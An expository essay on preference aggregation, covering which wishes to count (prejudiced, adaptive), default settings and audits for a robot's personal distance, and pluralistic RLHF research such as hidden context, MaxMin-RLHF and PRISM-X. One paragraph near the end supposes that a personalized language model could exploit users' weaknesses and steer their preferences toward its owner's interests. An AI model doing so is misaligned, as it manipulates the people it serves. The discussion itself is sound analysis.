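Harsanyi, whose argument for adding up utilities supports the average setting, did not think every wish should be included in the sum. He accepted a principle he called preference autonomy, that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for them. But he distinguished manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from true preferences, which the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. He thought only true preferences should count. A wish to keep away from a group because of a false belief about disease would not count, since the person would lose it on learning the facts.

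*Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives a related example. A pupil has good reason to resent a bad teacher, but it makes no sense to dislike a stranger many years later because they look or sound like that teacher. Some people who keep farther away from speakers with a particular accent may do so because of a similar past experience.

Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are true preferences. He argued that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". A system that followed this rule would ignore a user's wish to humiliate someone but still respect the same user's wish to stay 140 cm from strangers.

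This exclusion may not cover most of the distances people keep out of prejudice. A man may feel uneasy near Black strangers while knowing that his unease is unreasonable and wishing no one harm. His preference then involves no factual error to correct and no malice to exclude. Harsanyi himself said that no one had yet found a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

In The New York Review of Books in 1976, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences from external ones. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good, and an external preference is about which goods other people get. In a town that can afford either a pool or a theatre, a swimmer who wants the pool has a personal preference, while a non-swimmer who wants it because he admires athletes has an external one. If officials count the non-swimmer's preference, swimmers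 benefit from his wish as well as their own, and theatregoers lose partly because others think less of their way of life.

A user's wish to stand farther from people of one race looks personal because it concerns the user's own comfort, but it closely resembles a preference that Dworkin called "parasitic" on external ones. His example was a white law student's preference for white classmates. Such a preference, he said, often comes from contempt for Black people or from racist political views. He argued that where this prejudice is common, nobody can separate the personal part of the preference from the rest, so no argument based on total satisfaction can fairly justify putting the minority at a disadvantage.

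The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to Dworkin's argument on the ground that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, accepts that Dworkin's charge of double counting assumes its conclusion, but still defends the exclusion. Chang argues that someone who gives equal weight to everybody's interests cannot also give weight to a wish that rests on unequal concern for others. The exclusion also has to be complete, because if officials only discounted such wishes, a large enough majority would still outweigh the minority.

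Chang thinks Dworkin goes too far, however, in excluding personal preferences that have moral or political roots. Officials who ignored the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling would have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang would let people act on such views in their own lives, but not impose them on others. Applied to distance, this suggests that a user may step back from anyone for any reason, but the system should not hold another person's avatar farther away because of the avatar's race.

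A woman's wish for more room from unfamiliar men than from unfamiliar women is a difficult case. She may want it out of fear of harassment rather than contempt, but people also cite fear as their reason for avoiding a racial minority, so fear alone can't decide which wishes should count. A virtual world could avoid judging motives by letting every user choose a longer distance from all strangers and block particular people. This would fit the woman's wish less exactly than a rule about men, and she would sometimes be able to block a man only after he had come too close.

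The political theorist Robert Goodin calls disregarding some wishes "laundering preferences". He compares input filters, which exclude some wishes from the count, with output filters such as legal rights, which count every wish but forbid certain results. A maximum distance is an output filter because it limits how far away the system can keep anyone. Leaving race out of the program's data is an input filter. Goodin prefers input filters because counting a degrading wish already shows disrespect, even if a right later blocks the result.

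He also looks for reasons to filter that come from the person's own wishes. People have preferences about their preferences, and someone who discovers that they keep 10 cm farther from Black neighbours may want to stop. A system could ask whether a user wants race to affect the setting. Goodin also notes that people tend to put forward more public-spirited wishes when they must state them in front of others, so many users would probably say no. This approach doesn't work for a user who says yes, because the designer then needs a reason to filter that the user doesn't share.

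### Wishes shaped by deprivation

A wish can also be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described how people can stop wanting what they can't have without noticing the change, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation and distinguished it from deliberately learning to be content with less.

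In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in a village in southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not complain until a government programme showed them that their condition could be different. Nussbaum concluded that people's satisfaction is not enough to judge how well they live, and proposed a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, whether or not they have learned to ask for them.

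Something similar could happen with distance. A resident who has spent years in a crowded care home, where asking for space never worked, may let a robot come to 50 cm without objecting. Per-user adaptation would record 50 cm as the resident's preferred distance, but the resident may have given up on getting more space rather than gradually grown comfortable with the robot.

The designer shouldn't simply overrule the resident. All preferences have causes, and a person who grew up in a large family may really enjoy being close to others. An easy test, based on Elster's idea, is to make the alternative real and see whether the wish lasts. Staff could start the robot at 1 m, give the resident a button that always works, and ask again after a few weeks. If the resident still chooses 50 cm, the designer has little reason to doubt that wish. Prejudiced wishes should be treated differently because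 they are left out to protect other people, whether or not they would last through such a test.

### Whose values does the filter express?

The obvious objection is that designers would be replacing users' values with their own. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, raises this objection against Harsanyi, who excluded choices made rashly or in strong excitement. Heath considers Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. Whoever decides what a person would want if calm and well informed has a lot of power over that person. A company could use the same reasoning to dismiss complaints about its robot as irrational.

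This is a strong objection to correcting people for their own good, and a reason to believe a user who says that 140 cm is right. The objection is weaker when the filter protects somebody else. A system that holds Black avatars farther away enforces one side's wish against the other's, so it isn't neutral between its users. The designer also can't avoid a choice by letting the program learn freely, because someone has to decide whether to give it data on skin colour.

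A further objection is that ignoring wishes about other people can leave everyone worse off. In Amartya Sen's example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. The prude would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it, and the lewd man would most like to see the prude shocked by it. If only their wishes about their own reading count, the lewd man gets the book, although both would prefer the prude to have it. Chang adopts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's solution, which lets people give up their rights by agreement. A shared distance can work the same way. Tom starts with a claim to 140 cm but can waive it for Maya whenever he likes.

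A designer can keep the filter narrow by restricting only what the distance may depend on and letting the user choose the number of centimetres. If the designer states in the settings menu that the distance can't depend on race, users who disagree at least know what they are objecting to.

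## Combining the methods and checking the result

A designer can combine these methods in one robot. It can keep to fixed safety limits, start each encounter at a cautious distance, offer a visible control for changing that distance, adjust towards the person's own preference as it gathers evidence, and return to the starting distance when the situation changes. The starting distance matters most, because many people will never ask the robot to change it.

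### Fixing the limits

The designer sets a minimum distance for safety before taking anyone's preference into account. A single minimum for all speeds is easy to test and explain, but it has to allow for the robot's top speed. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 m per second would have to stay almost 1.9 m from everyone, even when it is barely moving. A minimum that shrinks as the robot slows down needs more testing, but at 0.2 m per second the same stopping formula gives only 12 cm, which leaves nearly the whole range of distances open to preference.

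A maximum distance is also useful, because a robot that answers spoken questions has to stay within earshot. At this stage the designer should also decide which facts, such as a person's race, must not affect the distance. The user chooses the distance within these limits, much as in proposals to personalize language models within fixed bounds.

### Choosing where to start

Legal scholars have studied starting points for decades because contracts leave gaps that the law has to fill. A default rule applies unless the parties choose something else. In American sales law, for example, the buyer collects the goods from the seller unless they agree otherwise. According to *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (Porat and Strahilevitz, 2014), the most influential theory is that a default should match what the majority would have agreed on. Fewer people then have to change it.

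There is no such majority for distance, since few people want exactly the same one. The median would win a vote, but it doesn't account for how much people mind being closer or farther than they prefer. In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2012) describes a case where 55% of people slightly prefer one default and 45% strongly prefer another. He would probably choose the second. The quantile rule applies the same reasoning to crowding, and in the example population it gives a starting distance between 125 and 141 cm.

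A designer could also set no default and make everyone choose. Sunstein recommends this "active choosing" when people differ, know the subject and want to decide, and when whoever would set the default lacks information. Comfortable distance meets most of these conditions, but asking takes time. A household robot can reasonably ask on its first day, but a delivery robot can't reasonably ask everyone in a corridor. Sunstein's "simplified active choosing", which lets people skip the question and accept a default, would suit the household robot well.

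His third option is a default personalized from what the designer already knows about someone. If the default is accurate and the designer is trustworthy, people get most of the benefit of choosing without the effort, although they learn less about what they want. Porat and Strahilevitz would personalize defaults extensively. For example, they suggest different inheritance rules for men and women who die without a will, because studies they cite found that husbands left about 80% of their estates to their wives, while wives left about 40% to their husbands. They admit that a default based on one visible trait is imprecise and can be morally objectionable, but they expect combining many traits to work better.

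In Sunstein's example, most women who marry take their husband's name and most men keep their own, but a state that presumed this would be discriminating even though it was usually right. A robot that set its distance by nationality would be open to the same objection, and its guesses would be less accurate.

Porat and Strahilevitz also propose giving a small sample of people, whom they call "guinea pigs", plenty of information and time to choose, then using their choices as defaults for people who resemble them. A building's operator could do this without classifying anyone, by running careful stop trials with a random sample of visitors and setting the robot's default distance to a high quantile of the results.

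In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a different kind of default, which penalizes people with private information so that they reveal it. A robot that starts 2 m away works like this, because anyone who wants it nearer has a reason to say so. But only about 3% of the example population want a distance within 15 cm of 2 m, so nearly everyone would have to speak up. The legal scholar Eric Posner objected to such defaults in general on the grounds that opting out is burdensome, so a default that most people like is better. Starting at 2 m makes sense when a robot is about to spend several minutes with someone and can approach until they stop it. For shorter encounters, a start between 125 and 141 cm is better.

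### Will people use the control?

People who don't use a control get the default. In *Do users change their settings?*, Spool (2011) describes collecting the settings files of several hundred users of an early version of Microsoft Word. Fewer than 5% had changed any of its more than 150 settings. Automatic saving was off by default, and users he interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a good reason, but a programmer had filled the file with zeroes as a placeholder because nobody had told him the proper values. Programmers and designers, by contrast, often changed more than 40% of the settings, so the people who build a control are poor judges of how many others will use it.

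Spool's survey was informal, but other evidence also shows that defaults persist. New Jersey's default car insurance was once a cheap policy without a full right to sue, and about 20% of drivers paid to add that right. Pennsylvania's default included it at a higher price, and 75% kept it. Sunstein reports both figures and cites a television study in which a 10% rise in a programme's audience raised the next programme's audience by 2 to 3%. Viewers can change the channel by pressing one button, so making a control easy to use isn't enough to get people to use it.

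However, people may keep a default because they like it. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran an experiment with 2,354 internet users, nearly all of whom used Google. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. They paid another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Two months later, Bing's share among those who had accepted was still 46%. Of the people who kept using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy.

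Some people don't know that they have a choice. *Nudgeable, to a degree*, an experiment with thermostats in university residences, found that some residents kept the default temperature because they didn't believe they could change it. Others can't change a default on their own. Meta reports that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds stayed within the default restrictions on Instagram's teen accounts, but users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them.

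None of these studies concerned distance. A robot that stands too close is harder to ignore than a setting in a menu, and a person can step back without finding a button, so overrides may be more common than in those studies. The designer can help by putting the control on the robot's body and having the robot mention it once. More frequent reminders would reach more people but interrupt everyone.

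Asking for more room should be at least as easy as asking for less. In 2010, the US Federal Reserve barred banks from charging overdraft fees unless customers signed up for overdraft cover. Banks that wanted the fees let people sign up by pressing a button at a cash machine, and one described the choice as keeping the account "working the same". Many customers signed up. A shop whose robot sold more when it stood closer would have a similar motive to talk people out of starting at a cautious distance.

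### Moving closer and starting again

When someone does respond, the updating formula determines how much one reading should change the estimate, but the designer still has to decide how the robot moves. If someone asks for more room, the robot should back away at once, since crowding is the more unpleasant error. If someone says "closer", it should approach slowly until the person stops it. For a person who wants 80 cm, coming in from 141 cm at 10 cm per second takes about six seconds, and it gives the robot a proper stop trial. Advancing 10 cm per request would make that person ask six times.

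The robot then has to decide when a stored distance no longer applies. Starting over after every change of task, place or company is simple and protects people whose wishes have changed, but everyone else has to repeat themselves. As a rough guide from the example population, if the robot has run four stop trials with someone and a new situation then changes their preferred distance by an unpredictable amount, the old value remains a better guess than the population average unless the change is typically more than about 42 cm.

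The 12 cm difference between giving a robot commands and looking under cups on its tray is well below this limit, so the robot can keep the stored value and add some margin. The 58 cm difference between the quiet and the loud robot receptionist is above the limit. A 54% rise would add 54 cm to a distance of 100 cm, which is also above it. A robot should therefore start again after a new voice or an event like the pandemic. It should also start again when another person joins, because the stored distance does not show what distance the newcomer wants.

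### All the methods on the example population

The table gives each method's results for the example population. Average excess is how much farther the robot stands than people prefer, counting crowded people as zero. The last column counts each centimetre of excess as 1 and each centimetre of crowding as 2.9. In the combined procedure, the robot starts at 141 cm, and people who respond get one stop trial and a 9 cm margin.

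| Method | Root mean squared miss | Near group crowded | Far group crowded | Near group's average excess | Far group's average excess | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average setting, 110 cm | 42 cm | 16% | 84% | 32 cm | 2 cm | 68 |
| Cautious default, 141 cm | 53 cm | 2% | 49% | 61 cm | 12 cm | 54 |
| Cautious default, 165 cm | 69 cm | under 1% | 20% | 85 cm | 28 cm | 62 |
| Correct group averages, 80 and 140 cm | 30 cm | 50% | 50% | 12 cm | 12 cm | 47 |
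| Group averages with margin, 100 and 160 cm | 36 cm | 25% | 25% | 25 cm | 25 cm | 38 |
| One stop trial each, 9 cm margin | 17 cm | 18% | 34% | 14 cm | 9 cm | 18 |
| Four stop trials each, 5 cm margin | 9 cm | 21% | 29% | 7 cm | 5 cm | 9 |
| Combined procedure, 5% respond | 51 cm | 3% | 48% | 59 cm | 12 cm | 52 |
| Combined procedure, half respond | 39 cm | 10% | 41% | 37 cm | 11 cm | 36 |

Personal settings have by far the smallest misses, even though 165 cm crowds fewer people. The share of people crowded can mislead because it ignores how badly they are crowded. At 141 cm, the crowded members of the far group would like another 24 cm on average. After one stop trial, about a third of the far group are still crowded, but by only 9 cm on average, which is less than the variation between one person's trials.

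How well the combined procedure works depends on how many people respond. If only 5% do, as with the settings in Word, it is hardly better than leaving the robot at 141 cm. About 39% have to respond before its root mean squared miss falls below that of the average setting. To match correct group labels with a margin on the last column, it needs about 45% to respond. The required response rate would fall to 18% if a fifth of the variation lay between groups, as in the rough estimate for countries, and mistaken labels would lower it further.

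If too near and too far were equally bad, the robot should start at 110 cm and use no margins. Changing how bad one is relative to the other can't make a fixed distance better than a personal one for people who respond, because the designer can adjust the personal margin too. Poor readings, however, can make the fixed distance better. With an error of 40 cm, which is plausible for guesses from body movements, one reading is about as informative as a correct group label. For someone who passes the robot once, only the starting distance matters.

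These results leave out the time people spend answering. They also assume that people who respond want the same range of distances as people who don't. That is unlikely, because people with the most to gain have the most reason to respond.

### Meta's Personal Boundary

Meta's Personal Boundary, which keeps avatars apart in Horizon Worlds, combines several of these steps. When Meta introduced it on 4 February 2022, each avatar had a bubble with a radius of two virtual feet, which kept avatars about four feet apart by default, according to Engadget's *Meta adds 'personal boundaries' to Horizon Worlds and Venues to fight harassment*. Avatars' hands already disappeared when they intruded on someone. Sharma, the Meta vice president who announced the barrier, wrote that it was always on because this would help set norms of behaviour in a new medium.

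That lasted less than six weeks. On 15 March, Meta let users change the setting or switch the barrier off, and made it apply by default only to people the user didn't follow back. Following someone is a crude sign of friendship, but using it saves the user from setting a distance for each person. The December 2023 version also made intruding avatars fade faster. While testing it, Meta left each user's setting unchanged, which is good practice whenever a designer revises a default.

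According to Meta's current help page, switching the barrier off still leaves a small boundary so that two avatars can't stand in the same place. Children aged 10 to 12 start with the barrier on for everyone, and parents can lock a teenager's setting. In 2022, Meta said it would explore letting people choose the size of the barrier, but the help page doesn't list that option. If users resembled the example population, another avatar right at the edge of a 120 cm barrier would crowd 9% of the near group and 75% of the far group. Meta's announcements don't report how many users changed the setting.

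The barrier now applies to a shrinking part of Horizon Worlds. In March 2026, a Meta community manager announced in *Updates to Your Meta Quest Experience in 2026* (MisterOsiris, 2026) that its virtual-reality worlds would close on 15 June. Ahmad (2026) reports in *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash* that Meta reversed the decision about a day later, after fans complained, and promised limited support for existing games. Luna (2026) reports in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* that most worlds are moving to Horizon Create, an app for mobile games. The barrier keeps space around people in headsets but lets mobile users stand close to one another, so it will matter less as the audience moves to phones.

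### Auditing the result

An audit should start with coverage in each group. Suppose half of all users respond to the robot in the combined procedure, but those who respond are all in the near group, perhaps because the robot speaks only that group's language. The average loss is then 32, which is better than the 36 in the table, where half of each group respond. Yet 49% of the far group are still crowded, the same share as without the control.

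Even a method that treats everyone alike can favour one group. After one stop trial, the updating formula pulls each estimate slightly towards the overall average. This places the robot about 3 cm too near for the typical member of the far group and 3 cm too far for the typical member of the near group, before any margin. The difference shrinks with more readings, but a robot that meets most people once would not get those readings.

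The auditor needs to know people's groups to check this, but the robot shouldn't use them to set its distance. A separate voluntary survey can give the auditor this information without giving it to the robot. About 100 randomly chosen people per group are enough to estimate coverage to within 10 percentage points. These people should do stop trials, because data from people who chose to use the control would leave out everyone who didn't use it.

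The auditor can use the same trials to find the worst-served tenth. People should be ranked by discomfort instead of centimetres, since having the robot slightly too close can be as uncomfortable as having it much too far away. With the slopes that Welsch and colleagues measured, the worst-served tenth at 141 cm consists of people who would like at least 35 cm more room and people who would like the robot at least 1 m closer. A single new distance can't help both groups, so only personal settings would help here. If most of the tenth wanted a change in the same direction, the designer could adjust the starting distance instead.

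How often people override the default is easier to measure. Sunstein suggests that if 2% of people opt out of one default and 50% opt out of another, the first is probably better. That inference is safe only if people know about the control and can use it. Word users left automatic saving off because they trusted the default, though nobody had deliberately chosen it. The auditor should therefore compare the override rate with what the random sample wanted. If 40% of the sample wanted at least 15 cm more room but only 3% of users asked for it, the low rate suggests that the control has failed.

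People who leave without complaining are the hardest to count, because they disappear from the records. Suppose a robot stands at 110 cm in the example population, and everyone it crowds by more than 30 cm walks away, which is about 26% of people. Only 32% of those who remain are crowded, compared with 50% of everyone who met the robot, so the robot seems to be doing better than it is. If the designer recalculates the average preferred distance from the people who stayed, it falls to 91 cm. Moving the robot there would drive away more of the far group and lower the next average again.

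To detect this, the operator can vary the starting distance at random, for example between 125 and 141 cm, and record how many encounters end early. If more people leave at the shorter distance, crowding is the likely reason. Reliably telling a 15% departure rate from a 10% rate takes about 700 visitors at each distance, which a busy lobby could supply in a few weeks. A private home has too few visitors for this test, so someone has to ask people there why they stopped using the robot.

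## What changes when the preferences concern a language model's answers

People also disagree about how a language model should answer them. Some want two sentences and others a full explanation, and some like caveats that others find evasive. Like the robot's designer, the company that trains the model can give everybody the same behaviour or adapt it to each person. But an answer can't be described by one number the way a distance can, and a person who likes an answer may still be worse off for having read it.

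### How pairwise choices become a reward

The usual way to train a model on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score r that predicts these choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

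P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model usually gets no information about who made each choice. If 80% of choices favour A, it scores A about 1.39 points above B (the natural logarithm of 80/20), whether four raters in five always pick A or every rater picks A four times in five. An even split gives equal scores, even if half the raters love A and the other half hate it.

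Later training can make a model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even when the majority is modest. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the ideal outcome of this training gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose 60% of choices favour A over B, and the model originally wrote each equally often. With β = 1, the trained model writes A 60% of the time. With β = 10, it writes A 98% of the time, so people who prefer B rarely get it.

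### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) used the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that, with hidden context, a reward model trained on all raters' pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

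Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The table assumes that 80% of raters are high-income and uses invented scores for how useful each answer is:

| Answer about | High-income students | Low-income students | Average usefulness | Borda score |
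|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the essay | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 80% |
| Private scholarships | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 50% |
| The Pell Grant | 4 | 10 | 5.2 | 20% |

The grant answer is the most useful on average but has the lowest Borda score. A pairwise choice records which answer someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average usefulness from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many there are. The Borda order does match the order of average usefulness if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The grant answer doesn't meet that condition because a few people care about the grant far more than the rest do.

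A robot's designer has a similar difficulty comparing one person's discomfort with another's, but the designer can at least measure in centimetres how far each person is from their ideal point. Pairwise choices between a language model's answers don't provide that distance.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers with both strong supporters and strong opponents, and critics say this rewards blandness. The result also depends on which alternatives raters see. If the five people with ideal points of 60, 70, 90, 100 and 180 cm compare those five distances in pairs, the median, 90 cm, has the highest Borda score at 65%, and 70 cm has 60%. If 40 and 45 cm are added to the list, 70 cm rises to 73% and overtakes 90 cm, which rises to 70%, even though neither new distance is anyone's favourite. Language models produce many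 slightly different wordings of the same answer, so the number of versions in the training data can affect which answer wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. Researchers can use this drop to detect the hidden disagreement without labels showing which quality each rater judged.

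A reward model can also score each answer by the low end of its range of likely scores, much as a cautious default distance protects people who are easily crowded. In one test, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The best cautious version did so for 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66% compared with 68%. A wide range of scores shows that raters disagree, but it doesn't show which people prefer which answers.

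### Protecting the worst-served group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that a model trained on a single reward must serve some groups worse than the best model for those groups would. The minimum shortfall grows as a group's preferences differ more from everyone else's, and shrinks as the group's share of the data grows. What they call an impossibility result is close to the observation that no single distance suits both people who want 80 cm and people who want 140 cm.

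Their remedy alternates between estimating which group each rater belongs to and refitting a reward model for each group. It then applies the maximin rule to groups, training the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. They demonstrated the problem on film reviews, where the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted short text. A model trained on a single reward learned to write positively but not briefly. A review can be both positive and short, so protecting the minority need not make the results much worse for the majority. Maximin helps less when two groups want opposite things from the same feature, as with distance. *MPO* (2025) compares maximin with methods that assign a fixed weight to each reward and finds practical limitations in both.

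Such methods work best with data that record who expressed each preference. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to provide such data on a large scale. It contains 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 English-speaking online workers, and links every rating to a pseudonymous profile of the rater. Many of the conversations are about values or controversial subjects.

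In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) split PRISM's raters by education and found that the model tended to fit the smallest groups worst, which barely affected the average over all comparisons. Their training method lets the strength of preferences vary between comparisons, and it improved results averaged across groups without lowering the overall average. But it has to infer strength from the choices alone, so a careless rater can look like someone with a weak preference.

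Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared rules for combining groups' rewards. In federated training, each group keeps its data and sends only scores to a central server. The groups were countries in an international opinion survey, and the model, Gemma-2B, had to predict how people in them answer. The server combined the scores by taking the minimum, the average or the maximum, or by an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. For one version of the task, which asked the model to rank the possible answers, the results were:

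| Rule | Average score across groups | Score of the worst-served group | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

The adaptive rule gave the best average and the most even results. Srewa and colleagues also say it gave the best score for the worst-served group, but the 0.61 they cite is its average score. The worst-served group did slightly better under the plain average, and did worst under the rule that trains on the minimum score, which was meant to protect it. These differences are too small to rank the rules firmly, but they show that training on the minimum doesn't guarantee a better minimum. The fairness index measures only how equal the scores are, so a model that served every country equally badly would get a perfect score.

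### Whose feedback to collect

A developer can also help a poorly served group by asking its members more questions. Human feedback is expensive, so developers often let a language model guess what people would choose. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to decide which guesses to replace with real answers when the budget covers only 20% of comparisons.

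The program uses several other language models to estimate where the guesses are wrong. It then picks the comparison whose real answer would most increase a welfare measure, the sum of how accurately the data represent each person. The developer can give a chosen group more weight and also favour people whose preferences the data currently represent badly.

Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of people raised the accuracy of their data by 9 to 10 percentage points, but it used over a third of the budget and left others less well represented. Favouring badly represented people as well reduced the chosen group's gain but recovered much of the others' loss.

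Ding and colleagues then trained models on the data. With real answers for 20% of comparisons, their method achieved 75 to 86% of the improvement that real answers for all of them would have brought. Choosing the comparisons the model was least certain about achieved 40 to 49%. But changing the weights had little effect after training. In the two regions where the researchers varied them, no measure of how well the model predicted people's preferences moved by more than 0.13 percentage points. So a developer who gives a group priority when collecting data can't assume that the finished model will serve that group noticeably better.

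The preferences were also synthetic, since the answers treated as real came from a dataset of invented people. But thirteen human raters judged how well some of the trained models' replies suited these people, and ranked the new method above random selection.

### When several answers are acceptable

All these methods try to find the best answer, but a question may have more than one good answer. For example, 1957 and 1963 can both be good answers to the question of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three people judged each answer. They could accept as many answers as they liked.

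For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three judges. Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence that different cultural and historical viewpoints can each support a valid answer. Training towards a single winner would discard all but one of the acceptable answers.

The 79% is weaker evidence for that interpretation than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they judged. If they had accepted them at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported answers. Some of the written reasons do describe distinct viewpoints, such as reading a village proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult. The study shows that people often accept several answers, but it doesn't show how often they do so because of culture.

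This also happens with distance, but to a lesser degree, since a person may not notice a difference of 10 cm. An answer can give both 1957 and 1963 and explain the difference, but a robot can't stand at two distances at once. For some disagreements, a fuller answer is better than either a compromise or a separate answer for each person.

### Gârbacea's case for personal answers

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should stop looking for one answer that suits everybody. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced ones, pooled training produces a direct model, and the same happens with formality, detail and every other feature. Someone in the minority on several features gets a model that is wrong for them on each one. The number of people affected grows quickly as features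 are added. If people split 60 to 40 on five independent features, only 8% are in the majority on all five.

She claims that personalization is "a genuine Pareto improvement", one that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. People with unusual preferences, she says, get much better answers, and people with common preferences keep the answers they already like. She cites gains of 15 to 30% for personalized models on LaMP, a test of personalized text tasks.

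The claim is plausible for matters of style. If a model uses more equations when answering a physicist, a novice loses nothing. But this holds only if the model correctly predicts what each person wants and the answer affects nobody else.

Many answers affect other people. If two business partners ask about the same contract and each gets an account that suits their own view, both may be pleased but still end up in a dispute that a common account would have prevented. A landlord who likes blunt wording may get a letter that frightens a tenant, who had no part in setting the preference. Gârbacea herself warns that the shared information public debate needs could erode if everyone relies on a differently adapted model.

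A model that has learned someone's values and weaknesses could also manipulate that person with the arguments most likely to sway them. It could gradually shift their preferences towards whatever suits the model's owner. Their satisfaction would then be poor evidence that the model benefits them, just as a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a robot keeps a suitable distance if it has slowly got people used to it standing too close.

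A model that always confirms what people already think can also narrow what they learn, so they may never encounter ideas that would have changed their minds. Gârbacea replies that pooled training has a similar fault. She cites research in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after extensive use of language models. She also argues more broadly that giving everyone the majority's model is itself a form of manipulation.

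These replies show that both approaches carry risks, but the Pareto claim still fails if personalization leaves even one person worse off than the pooled model would. A more defensible claim is that the gains often outweigh the losses, but testing it requires weighing benefits to some people against harms to others.

To limit the risks, she proposes personalizing within fixed bounds. Models could freely adapt style, tone, length, format and level of expertise. On sensitive or value-laden subjects, they could adapt only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the model has inferred about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to others would stay the same for everyone. She would also require models to expose users to a range of views.

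Letting people choose the tone of a model's answers but not the substance is like letting them choose how far away a robot stays, above a safe minimum. However, tone is harder to separate from substance than comfort is from collision safety. A reassuring tone can make a bad plan sound sensible without any false statements.

### Do people prefer a model tuned to them?

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far. The researchers invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back after two years. Each person talked to four versions of a model without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the second on everybody's PRISM ratings, and tuned the third the same way but added a small set of learned numbers for each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

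| Version | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with the ordinary model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned, with personal settings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Personal description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from tuning on the pooled ratings, while personal settings added about 1.5 points, a quarter of the total. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences about answers. They also point out that a pooled model can adapt to people through their questions, because people who want different things tend to ask about different things. A robot passing someone in a corridor has no question from which to infer how much distance that person prefers.

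People liked the model with the personal description less than the ordinary one, so trying to personalize a model can leave people worse off by their own judgement. Descriptions based only on facts such as age, gender and employment did worst, with an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for descriptions that also summarised the person's earlier conversations and ratings. Much of the difference in popularity came from shorter answers, and personal prompts may work better with larger models.

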